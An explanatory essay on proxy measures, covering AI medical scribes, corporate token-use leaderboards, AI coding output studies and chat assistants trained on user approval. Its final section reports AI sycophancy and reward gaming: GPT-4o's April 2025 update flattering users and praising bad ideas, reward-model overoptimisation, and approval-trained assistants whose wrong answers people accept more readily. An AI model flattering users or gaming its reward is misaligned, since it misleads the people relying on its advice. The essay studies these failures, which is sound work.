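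A longer note doesn't always help in court either. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that scribes can make mistakes that are hard to detect and could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Each note still carries the doctor's signature, as *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) points out. The signature is a proxy for the doctor having checked the note, and it was a better proxy when the doctor had also written the note.

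### Minutes saved and exhaustion

The journal *NEJM AI* published two randomised trials of scribes in late 2025. Paul Lukac and colleagues ran one at UCLA and reported it in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). For two months, a third of the doctors could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third could use a competitor called Nabla, and the rest worked as usual. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the other trial, at the University of Wisconsin. Everyone in that trial got a scribe called Abridge, starting at one of three randomly assigned times.

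The changes below are relative to working without a scribe:

| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 238 doctors | 66 clinicians, mostly doctors |
| How much they used the scribe | 34% of visits (DAX), 30% (Nabla) | 71% of notes (median) |
| Time spent on notes | Nabla: 9.5% less; DAX: no clear change | About 22 minutes a day less |
| Exhaustion | DAX: −0.32; Nabla: −0.23 (scale of 0 to 4) | −0.44, combined with disengagement (scale of 1 to 5) |

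The AI scribe Nabla saved doctors at UCLA little time. Their average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. But doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla itself saved 23 seconds a note, or less than eight minutes over 20 patients. The average includes the many visits in which doctors didn't turn the scribe on, so regular users may have saved more.

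Without the control group, Nabla would have got credit for all 41 seconds. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reported that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days, but it had no control group, so the scribes may not account for the whole drop. Simulated visits can also mislead. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes cut documentation time by 69 per cent in a simulation.

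Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a much larger comparison at five medical centres, which also found modest savings. Clinicians with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10 per cent reduction, according to The University Network's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time*.

These time savings look too small to explain how much less exhausted the clinicians felt. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten of the Wisconsin participants, who talked about concentrating better on patients and having less to keep in their heads. If they are right, minutes saved is a proxy that understates the benefit. But everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and the Wisconsin trial accepted only people willing to use one, so some of the improvement may reflect their hopes for the scribe.

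*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty. It also finds that a new clinic adopting a scribe could plausibly see no fall in burnout.

The benefit of an AI scribe depends largely on what it replaces. In an emergency department study included in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, doctors spent 4.3 minutes on notes for each adult patient with the AI scribe Abridge, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. But human scribes are expensive. Wisconsin's health system has cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35, which reduced its costs by $4.4 million.

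### How good the notes are

The UCLA doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. They could report only the errors they noticed, and omissions are particularly hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. To catch one, the doctor has to remember what the patient said, which is part of the work the scribe was supposed to take over.

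In Wisconsin, a language model scored nearly 8,000 notes. They averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and scored lowest, at 3.97, on drawing the information together. Using a model makes it possible to check thousands of notes, but it may miss the same kinds of mistake that the scribe makes.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that, in a study for the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes were which, scored the human notes higher for every visit. Some of the recordings were difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both people wore masks.

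This study probably makes AI scribes look worse than they are in practice, since nobody corrected their drafts. The clinicians could also work from a recording, whereas a doctor who writes up the day's visits at 7 p.m. has only memory and a few jottings. The fairest comparison would be between that doctor's notes and AI drafts that a similarly tired doctor had reviewed. But the physician Rebecca Andrews says in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that reviewing the drafts has used up the time saved. In the two trials, doctors still saved a little time on average, except with DAX.

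### Higher bills

American insurers pay more for complex outpatient visits. Clinics bill each visit at a level from 1 to 5, and the note has to justify the level. Nabla's *What better documentation reveals about E/M coding* reports on an eight-week pilot at University of Toledo Health. Among returning patients, level 4 visits rose from 41 to 45 per cent of the total and level 5 visits from 3 to 5 per cent, even though the clinicians had no tool suggesting codes.

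For a doctor with 3,000 such visits a year, this would happen if 180 visits moved from level 3 to level 4 and 60 from level 4 to level 5. If each step adds $10 to $40, the clinic bills an extra $2,400 to $9,600 a year.

Better evidence comes from a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study that compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't. Adopters billed 5.8 per cent more *relative value units*, the measure of work that Medicare uses to set payments. The increase was worth about $3,000 a year per physician, and insurers rejected no more of their claims than before. But the physicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, and the study can't show how much of the increase came from extra care and how much from a change in coding. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one health system gained far more, $1,004 a month per provider.

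Other figures in this debate don't isolate the effect of scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that at six large health systems with scribes, the share of new-patient visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 13.5 to 19.5 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But most clinics didn't have AI scribes until well after 2018, the billing rules changed in 2021, and the analysis doesn't compare these systems with any that lacked scribes. Insurers' estimates, such as the $942 million in Emerson (2026), *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*, cover AI-assisted coding in general. Insurers also have an interest in the answer, as do the billing companies that, in LaPointe (2026), *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*, blame the payment system instead.

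Few people seem to doubt that scribes raise bills. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute says investors, insurers and providers all admit it in private (Advisory Board, 2026). People disagree about why. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* gives the innocent explanation that doctors who wrote their notes long after a visit forgot some of what they had done and so didn't bill for it. A scribe that records the whole visit would correct this. On this account, the new notes are a more accurate proxy for the doctor's work than the old ones were.

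The Wisconsin trial offers some support. Professional coders found that diagnosis codes matched the notes better when the scribe had written the notes, with an average score of 6.87 out of 10, against 5.94 otherwise. But a code can match the note even if the note exaggerates the visit. To check for that, auditors would need to listen to a random sample of recordings and judge how complex each visit was. Trilliant Health argues that the technology makes such audits easy, but GAO points out that some tools may not keep the recordings.

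Even if the innocent explanation is entirely right, someone has to pay the higher bills. If doctors used to leave a tenth of their work off the bill, complete notes will raise spending without fraud or any more care for patients.

### Thinking at the keyboard

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, argue that composing a note is part of a doctor's reasoning. To summarise a visit, a doctor has to decide what matters and test possible diagnoses against the facts, much as other writers discover gaps in an argument by writing it down. A doctor who has to explain why a headache is probably a migraine may notice that the patient's age makes this unlikely, but may miss it when approving a fluent AI-generated paragraph.

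They cite a Korean project in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted assessments before anaesthesia would harm clinical decisions. That is worrying, but it concerns bad drafts. To test the argument about reasoning, researchers could give doctors the same cases, have some write the assessment and others approve a good draft, and compare their diagnoses.

The usual reply is that typing also interferes with thinking, because it takes the doctor's eyes off the patient. A doctor who is watching the patient may see a wince that would not appear in a transcript. In a survey of about 1,900 patients in California, 23 per cent said their doctors paid more attention to taking notes than to them.

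The old notes also involved less composing than the argument suggests. Before the Wisconsin trial, 85 per cent of the clinicians used templates, and filling in a template takes little reasoning. A sensible compromise would be for the scribe to write up what the patient reported and the doctor to write the assessment and plan. This would save less time, but the doctor would still compose the part of the note where composing is most likely to help.

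### What researchers have measured in patients

Most patients accept scribes. Fewer than 10 per cent declined them at UCLA, and only 22 people declined in the Wisconsin trial. Patients in Wisconsin told interviewers that their clinicians were more attentive and that the notes were easier to read. But the team invited 856 patients and interviewed only 20, who may have been unusually enthusiastic.

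UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) sets out a more representative comparison, using routine surveys that ask patients whether the doctor explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time with them. These questions matter, but a patient can feel listened to and still get the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier survey cited by Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, some patients said they might withhold sensitive information from a doctor if a device was listening, which could leave the doctor unaware of a symptom.

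There is little evidence on physical harm. Doctors in the UCLA trial used scribes in about 15,000 visits, and the trial reported one mild safety event. With no serious events in that many visits, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 5,000, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of visits. This estimate assumes that doctors noticed and reported every case.

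Wisconsin's health system has since produced more than 208,000 notes with its scribe. At a rate of 1 in 5,000, about 40 of them would have led to serious harm. The real number may well be close to zero, and scribes might even prevent harm by leaving doctors less exhausted and so less likely to make mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to compare missed diagnoses, medication errors and hospital admissions with and without a scribe, over far more visits than either trial included.

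## Counting AI use at work

Hospitals judged AI scribes by minutes saved and by how exhausted doctors felt, both fairly close to what they wanted from the software. In early 2026, several large technology companies judged AI in their own offices by how much staff used it. They counted *tokens*, the units of text, about four characters long, that AI companies use to measure and bill for the use of their models. A token count mostly reflects what a company has spent on AI, and it rises whether or not the work produces anything. Many employees ran up their counts on purpose, a practice that became known as *tokenmaxxing*.

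### How employees ran up the count

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the 250 heaviest users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each, and the top user used 281 billion. The leaderboard came down in April, two days after the news site The Information reported on it. Meta says the employee took it down without being asked.

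Nobody outside Meta knows what those 30 days cost. In *The Pulse*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely estimates the bill at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses, it would be about $300 million. Meta probably gets a discount, and Gergely guesses that it actually paid $100 million or more. Engineers there told him that many colleagues left agents running for little or no result. They also said that the people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, and that anyone who opened their prompts could see this.

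Microsoft has had a similar dashboard since January. Its top five included some of the company's most senior engineers, who had previously written little code, and vice-presidents made the top 20 despite spending most of the day in meetings. One fairly new engineer there had no interest in the ranking but feared looking like someone who "uses too little AI". This engineer described three ways of raising the count:

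- asking AI about things the documentation already explains, which takes ten times as long as looking them up
- having AI prototype a feature that the engineer has no intention of building, prompting it a few more times, and throwing the result away
- giving an agent jobs that would be much faster by hand, then watching it fail

Salesforce set a minimum that it expected employees to spend on AI coding tools. In the spring, it was $100 a month on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and $70 on Cursor, a rival. A widget on employees' Macs showed their spending beside the minimum and updated every 15 minutes. Some staff reached the minimum by having the tools write software unrelated to their jobs. Another tool let employees look up any colleague's spending, and many used it to find the average and spend slightly more. Not everyone can be above average, and if all the staff aimed for 5 per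 cent above the previous month's average, it would double in about 14 months even if they had no more work to do.

In May the Financial Times reported the same behaviour at Amazon, where staff were using an in-house agent tool, MeshClaw, to automate unnecessary tasks (Ars Technica, *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools*, 2026). Amazon had told employees that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that several employees worried that managers were watching the counts anyway. On 29 May the company shut down Kirorank, a leaderboard that a group of employees had built. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," the senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff (HCAMag, *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*). Amazon called the leaderboard an unapproved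 trial version and told Fortune (2026) that it discourages judging developers by their token use.

Uber ranked its teams by total use of AI tools and spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, according to Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. Spending it that fast doesn't prove the money was wasted, since the company may have underestimated how useful the tools would be. But its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said "That link is not there yet" when asked to connect the extra AI use to useful features for customers.

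### From minimums to caps

By mid-June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting how much AI their staff could use (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Uber capped each employee at $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. Microsoft followed in August with budgets for each division and a cheaper default model, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*. In a leaked spreadsheet where about 350 Microsoft employees entered their own AI spending, the median was roughly $300 for 28 days, and one person had spent $28,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*).

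In August Uber's chief technology officer emphasised a different number, saying that four times as many employees were using the most capable tools and that the cost per token had fallen. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, notes that he didn't say whether total use had gone up or down. A company's bill can grow a lot even when the price per token falls. Rogelberg cites a consultancy's finding that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while companies' consumption grew by 450 per cent. At half the price and 5.5 times the volume, spending would have risen to 2.75 times what it was.

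All this probably makes tokenmaxxing sound more common than it was. In *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) draw on conversations with more than 50 business customers and blame the famous cases on poor incentives and lax oversight at a few companies. At many of the other companies, most employees never came near their limits. Among customers of Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, the median firm spent $136 a year per employee on AI, while the top 1 per cent spent almost $90,000. Huang and colleagues' firm sells forecasts of AI spending, and its customers may not be typical, but the gap between the median and the top 1 per cent is too large to dismiss.

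Caps also change how people work. Some staff now draft their ideas in Microsoft's free Copilot chat, which doesn't count towards their allowance, before using tokens on Claude. Huang and colleagues call this gaming the system, but it is also close to what a company trying to save money would want.

### The case for counting

A company that has just bought AI tools for 10,000 people has a problem if 6,000 never open them. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's approach unhealthy but told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Someone who has never used a coding agent can't judge whether it would help, and they lose little by wasting a few prompts to find out.

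This is a better reason for a modest target than for a leaderboard. Amazon also wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week. A developer who uses it on Monday already counts towards that week's target and gains nothing by wasting tokens on Tuesday. A leaderboard has no such stopping point, because developers can keep using more tokens to overtake each other.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, says his best engineer spends the equivalent of the engineer's salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. If so, the engineer costs about twice as much as before and does at least five times the work. But Bosworth doesn't say how he measured the gain, and his example is his best engineer. A brilliant engineer's heavy token use is little evidence that an average engineer would get more done if told to use more tokens. Many bad proxies rest on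 this kind of mistaken causal inference.

The companies promoting heavy use also tend to gain from it. Nvidia's chief executive said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, and Nvidia sells the chips that produce them. For a company that sells tokens, customers' token use is almost the goal itself, much as watch time is for a video platform funded by advertising.

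One long-serving Meta engineer suspects that more usage was the real aim there too. Every session with a coding agent leaves a record of what the programmer asked and what the agent did, and Meta could train its next coding model on those records. This guess fits badly with Meta's account that an employee built the board independently. If the guess is right, the token count was a tolerable proxy for what Meta wanted, although records of people requesting prototypes they don't need are presumably less useful for training than records of real work.

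Shopify's experience is the best evidence that a company can count tokens sensibly. It built a leaderboard in 2025, the earliest that Gergely knows of, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, checked what the heaviest users were doing. If somebody had spent $1,000 in a month, he wanted to see whether they were building something good, and he would have questioned anyone who had spent it on nothing. Shopify later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" so that people wouldn't compete on it, and added an automatic cut-off for sudden jumps in daily spending, which users can lift if they meant to spend that much. The cut-off has caught agents running out of control and exposed faults in the company's own systems.

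Thawar also found cost per token more useful to track than total tokens used, because the people with the most expensive tokens turned out to be doing difficult work. That would presumably stop being true if Shopify rewarded employees for a high cost per token. The evidence that the dashboard worked is Thawar's own account, though he did look at the work itself.

### When only one of two tasks counts

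The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding a measurable task can make people do the rest of their job worse. In *A 50-year-old economics law*, Lopopolo (2026) uses their multitask model to argue that the more a company rewards token use, the less attention employees give to improving products and reducing errors. This can happen even when employees care about doing good work.

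Suppose an engineer spends *m* hours a day on AI use that the company can measure and *q* hours on careful work, such as checking designs, that it can't. The company pays a reward *b*, in money or status, for each measured hour. Each hour of careful work is worth 6 to the engineer in pride and reputation. Effort is tiring, and time spent on one task makes the other more tiring too, so the engineer chooses *m* and *q* to make this as large as possible:

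*bm* + 6*q* − (*m*² + *q*² + *mq*)/2

When *m* and *q* are both above zero, the best choice satisfies *m* + *q*/2 = *b* and *q* + *m*/2 = 6. Suppose each hour of careful work is worth 3 to the company. The first two hours of AI use are worth 4 each, because the engineer learns what the tools can do, and any further hours are padding worth nothing.

| Reward per measured hour | Hours of AI use | Hours of careful work | Value to the company |
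|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

A mild reward helps here, as Luria would expect, because it gets the engineer to try the tools. Under a strong reward, the engineer works twice as long as at the start and produces less than half as much. Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of reasoning to explain why so many employers pay a fixed salary even when they could pay for something measurable. If the company can't reward careful work directly, it may do best not to reward the other task very much.

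Lopopolo describes what happened at Meta as surrogation, the mistake of taking a measure for the goal. Some managers may make this mistake, but the Microsoft engineer knew which prompts were pointless and sent them to protect a job. Explaining that tokens aren't the same as productivity wouldn't change this engineer's behavior.

The model fits some of the tricks better than others. Asking AI a question that the documentation answers takes up the engineer's time. Leaving an agent running overnight takes hardly any, so the engineer can do that and still work carefully all day. It then mostly wastes the company's money, which is easier to recover from than a product full of mistakes.

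### From lines of code to apps that people use

Token counts measure what goes into the work rather than what it produces. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier.

The tools belong to three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code running on a programmer's own computer, edit files while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task unsupervised and then propose changes. The table shows how much each generation raised various kinds of output five to seven months after people adopted it. A *commit* is a saved bundle of changes, a *pull request* is a request to have changes reviewed and added to the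 main program, and a *release* is a packaged version for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

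The study's summary uses the figures in the last column, which show commits up by 180 per cent, projects by 50 and releases by 30. Quartz and other outlets reported 741 per cent more lines of code and 20 per cent more releases, the figures for supervised agents alone. Both sets of figures are correct, but Quartz calls these agents "conversational assistants", which makes them sound like chatbots, and describes commits as code submitted for review, which is closer to a pull request.

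The last column adds up effects measured on different people. The autocomplete figures come from developers who adopted it in 2022, and the agent figures come from developers who adopted agents in 2025. The percentages are also averages of each person's own change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a professional who goes from 20 to 60. Among the most active quarter of developers, supervised agents raised commits by 62 per cent, compared with 109 per cent across all developers.

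People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting increase in commits, while people who took up Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23 per cent more. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, but even if busy periods caused all of it, they could explain only a small part of the rise seen with agents.

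Releases rise much less than code, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the changes, fit them together and decide when the program is ready, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. In this explanation, nobody is gaming anything, and code written in good faith can still wait in a queue for review.

They describe the bottlenecks with a formula. If output at one stage grows by a factor *G*, output at the next stage grows by

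(0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is how strongly each stage responds to a small increase in what it receives from the stage before. The power of −3 reflects how badly extra code replaces human effort (it corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 1 or more would mean that unlimited code could eventually make up for limited reviewing). Putting in autocomplete's 228 per cent more lines and applying the formula repeatedly gives:

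| Stage | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

According to this formula, a tool that wrote unlimited code instantly but did nothing else would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Agents raised releases by more than that, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. The model's fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Demirer and colleagues chose its two constants to match these same five measurements, and they call it highly stylised. Still, the model explains how a company can write far more code yet ship only a little more.

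A release is still a proxy for useful software, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 a month in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions also rose greatly, and a long decline in new Android apps stopped. But total use of new apps in their first three months, judging by ratings or downloads, did not increase in any of these stores. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

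Many of the extra apps may be bad, or people may have too little time for new apps to notice even the good ones. The study's data can't separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, so its results can't be used to answer Macdonald's question about Uber. Its figures may also be too low now. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and agents have improved a good deal since.

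### Feeling faster

A programmer's own impression of speed is also unreliable. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer with it.

That result describes tools from early 2025 and a small group of experts, so it is a bad guide to what agents do now. METR's later follow-up found signs that newer tools did speed people up, but METR considered the evidence unreliable. Demirer and colleagues' results also suggest a speedup, on a much larger scale, though they measure output per week rather than time per task. The most lasting finding of the 2025 trial is the gap between how fast developers thought they were and how fast they actually were. If developers can be wrong about whether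 they are faster or slower, a manager can't settle the question by asking them.

A more recent survey, discussed in Newport's *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken*, shows a similar gap. The 6,000 office workers in it said AI saved them 11 hours a week on average, but only 13 per cent reported any improvement in their company's performance. They may have forgotten to count the time they spent waiting for agents or trying the same request in several tools. Or the savings may be real, but their companies may not have found a use for them yet. Newport points out that well before AI, email and chat apps also made people feel busy without being equally productive.

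### Tools and things shaped like tools

Will Manidis's essay *Tool Shaped Objects* (2026) argues that for much of the AI boom, the feeling of work is the product. His first example is a Japanese hand plane that costs up to $3,000 and takes days to set up. It cuts beautiful shavings, but a power planer does the same job much faster. His second is FarmVille, an online game in which almost any click makes the farm grow. He thinks many systems of AI agents are similar, with one agent reading an email, another drafting a reply, and others checking and logging it, to produce a memo that nobody reads.

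Manidis says that more tokens don't reliably bring more value, and that a chart of one against the other would usually look like "a cloud". That description fits Meta's leaderboard well. He also says that using a language model is easy to mistake for productive work because a fluent model can imitate almost any office job, whereas FarmVille could imitate only farming. People using a model may be less likely to notice the mistake than the woodworker with the hand plane, who usually knows that the setting-up is the hobby.

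But his claim that AI is "almost nowhere in output" was too strong when he made it in February and is wrong now. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the directing and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

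The AI bill for GitHub's rewrite was about $120,000. At Munis's price, the tokens that Meta's top user went through in 30 days would have cost $1.4 million, more than ten times as much. A company that ranked the two by tokens would probably rank GitHub's engineer far below Meta's top user.

Manidis accepts that language models are also real tools, and he expects careful use of them to greatly increase productivity. Rewriting existing software suits agents especially well, because the old program shows what the new one has to do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. Someone using an agent to create a new app has no old version to check it against, and may learn that nobody wants the app only after it reaches the app store.

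## Chat assistants trained on approval and return visits

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. OpenAI can see which answers people like and how often they come back, but it mostly can't tell whether the advice someone got about a quarrel with their sister was any good.

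Duolingo uses people's reactions to choose between reminders its staff have already written. The makers of chat assistants use reactions to train the assistant, which changes what it writes.

### From ratings to behaviour

Training on ratings begins with comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

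1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88. Developers adjust the reward model until these chances fit the choices that people made. The assistant then answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. To stop the assistant from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, developers usually have it maximise

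average score − β × (distance from the original assistant)

The distance is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new assistant's probabilities for each answer have moved from the old ones. A small β allows a lot of movement. The best trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to one.

This can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Suppose that people shown two otherwise equal answers choose the more flattering one 60 per cent of the time. The reward model will correctly give flattery a bonus of about 0.4 points. If the original assistant flattered people in one answer out of ten, and nothing else separates the answers, training has this effect:

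| β | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% |

People preferred the plainer answer four times out of ten, but a model trained with a low β (a weak penalty for departing from the original model) hardly ever gives it to them. The reward model predicts people's choices perfectly, but training strongly favors whichever answer the reward model predicts they will choose more often.

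In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a large set of real comparisons between answers and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

### A score that rises while quality falls

Reward models also make mistakes. The best-known study of the consequences is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2023 conference paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Having people judge the assistant at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained assistants to score highly on the smaller models.

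The smaller model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which they called the "gold" score, rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. They tried two ways of applying pressure. One was to generate *n* answers and keep the highest-scoring one, and the other was reinforcement learning, the kind of training described above. If *d* is the square root of the distance from the original assistant, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

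Best of *n*: *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Larger reward models, trained on more comparisons, delayed the fall. The penalty on distance did not improve the trade-off in these experiments and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

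The curve is now mainly of historical interest, and people often read too much into it. The "true" score was itself the output of a "gold" model, so the experiment shows how the scores of a model imitating the gold model diverge from the gold model's own, but not whether the gold model's scores reflect good answers. If the gold model had scored flattery highly, the gold score would have risen as the assistant became more flattering, and the chart would have looked like a success.

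Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Other teams have used several reward models at once, which helps, though less when the models all make the same mistakes. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) went back to using human judges and gave them a few minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After training on approval, the assistant was no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of its wrong answers.

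For programming and maths, developers can now avoid much of this by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, but no such check exists for personal advice, such as whether someone should ring their sister.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two OpenAI posts about GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, give an unusually frank account of how approval misled the company. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days of the trouble, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

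OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

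OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3 and the thumbs ratings raise it by 0.5. If the thumbs ratings have a fifth of the total weight, flattery lowers the total score by 0.14. If they have two-fifths, flattery raises it by 0.02, and training can have a large effect even with a bonus that small.

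The update then went through OpenAI's normal checks. The automatic tests looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new version, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. For the last check, which the company calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said this version felt off. It pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised people extravagantly.

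OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid sycophancy, but none of its launch checks tested for it, so the team had no measurement to support its unease. The company weighed that unease against the results of the user trial and decided to launch. OpenAI later wrote that this "was the wrong call."

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

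Trial users liked a version that so many people then mocked, which is a little odd. People may enjoy compliments at first and then tire of them, which would fit OpenAI's view that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Or the critics may have been a vocal minority, while most people kept enjoying it. OpenAI has published no figures that would settle this.

The rollback was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

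OpenAI also changed its release policy so that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. The company added a sycophancy test to its launch checks, planned an optional early-testing phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates. Letting testers' unease stop a launch is probably the most useful of these changes, because testers can notice problems that a sycophancy test would miss.

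Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data in training is risky. That seems about right for questions about a marriage but too strict for questions about a spreadsheet formula, where a thumbs-up mostly means that the formula worked.

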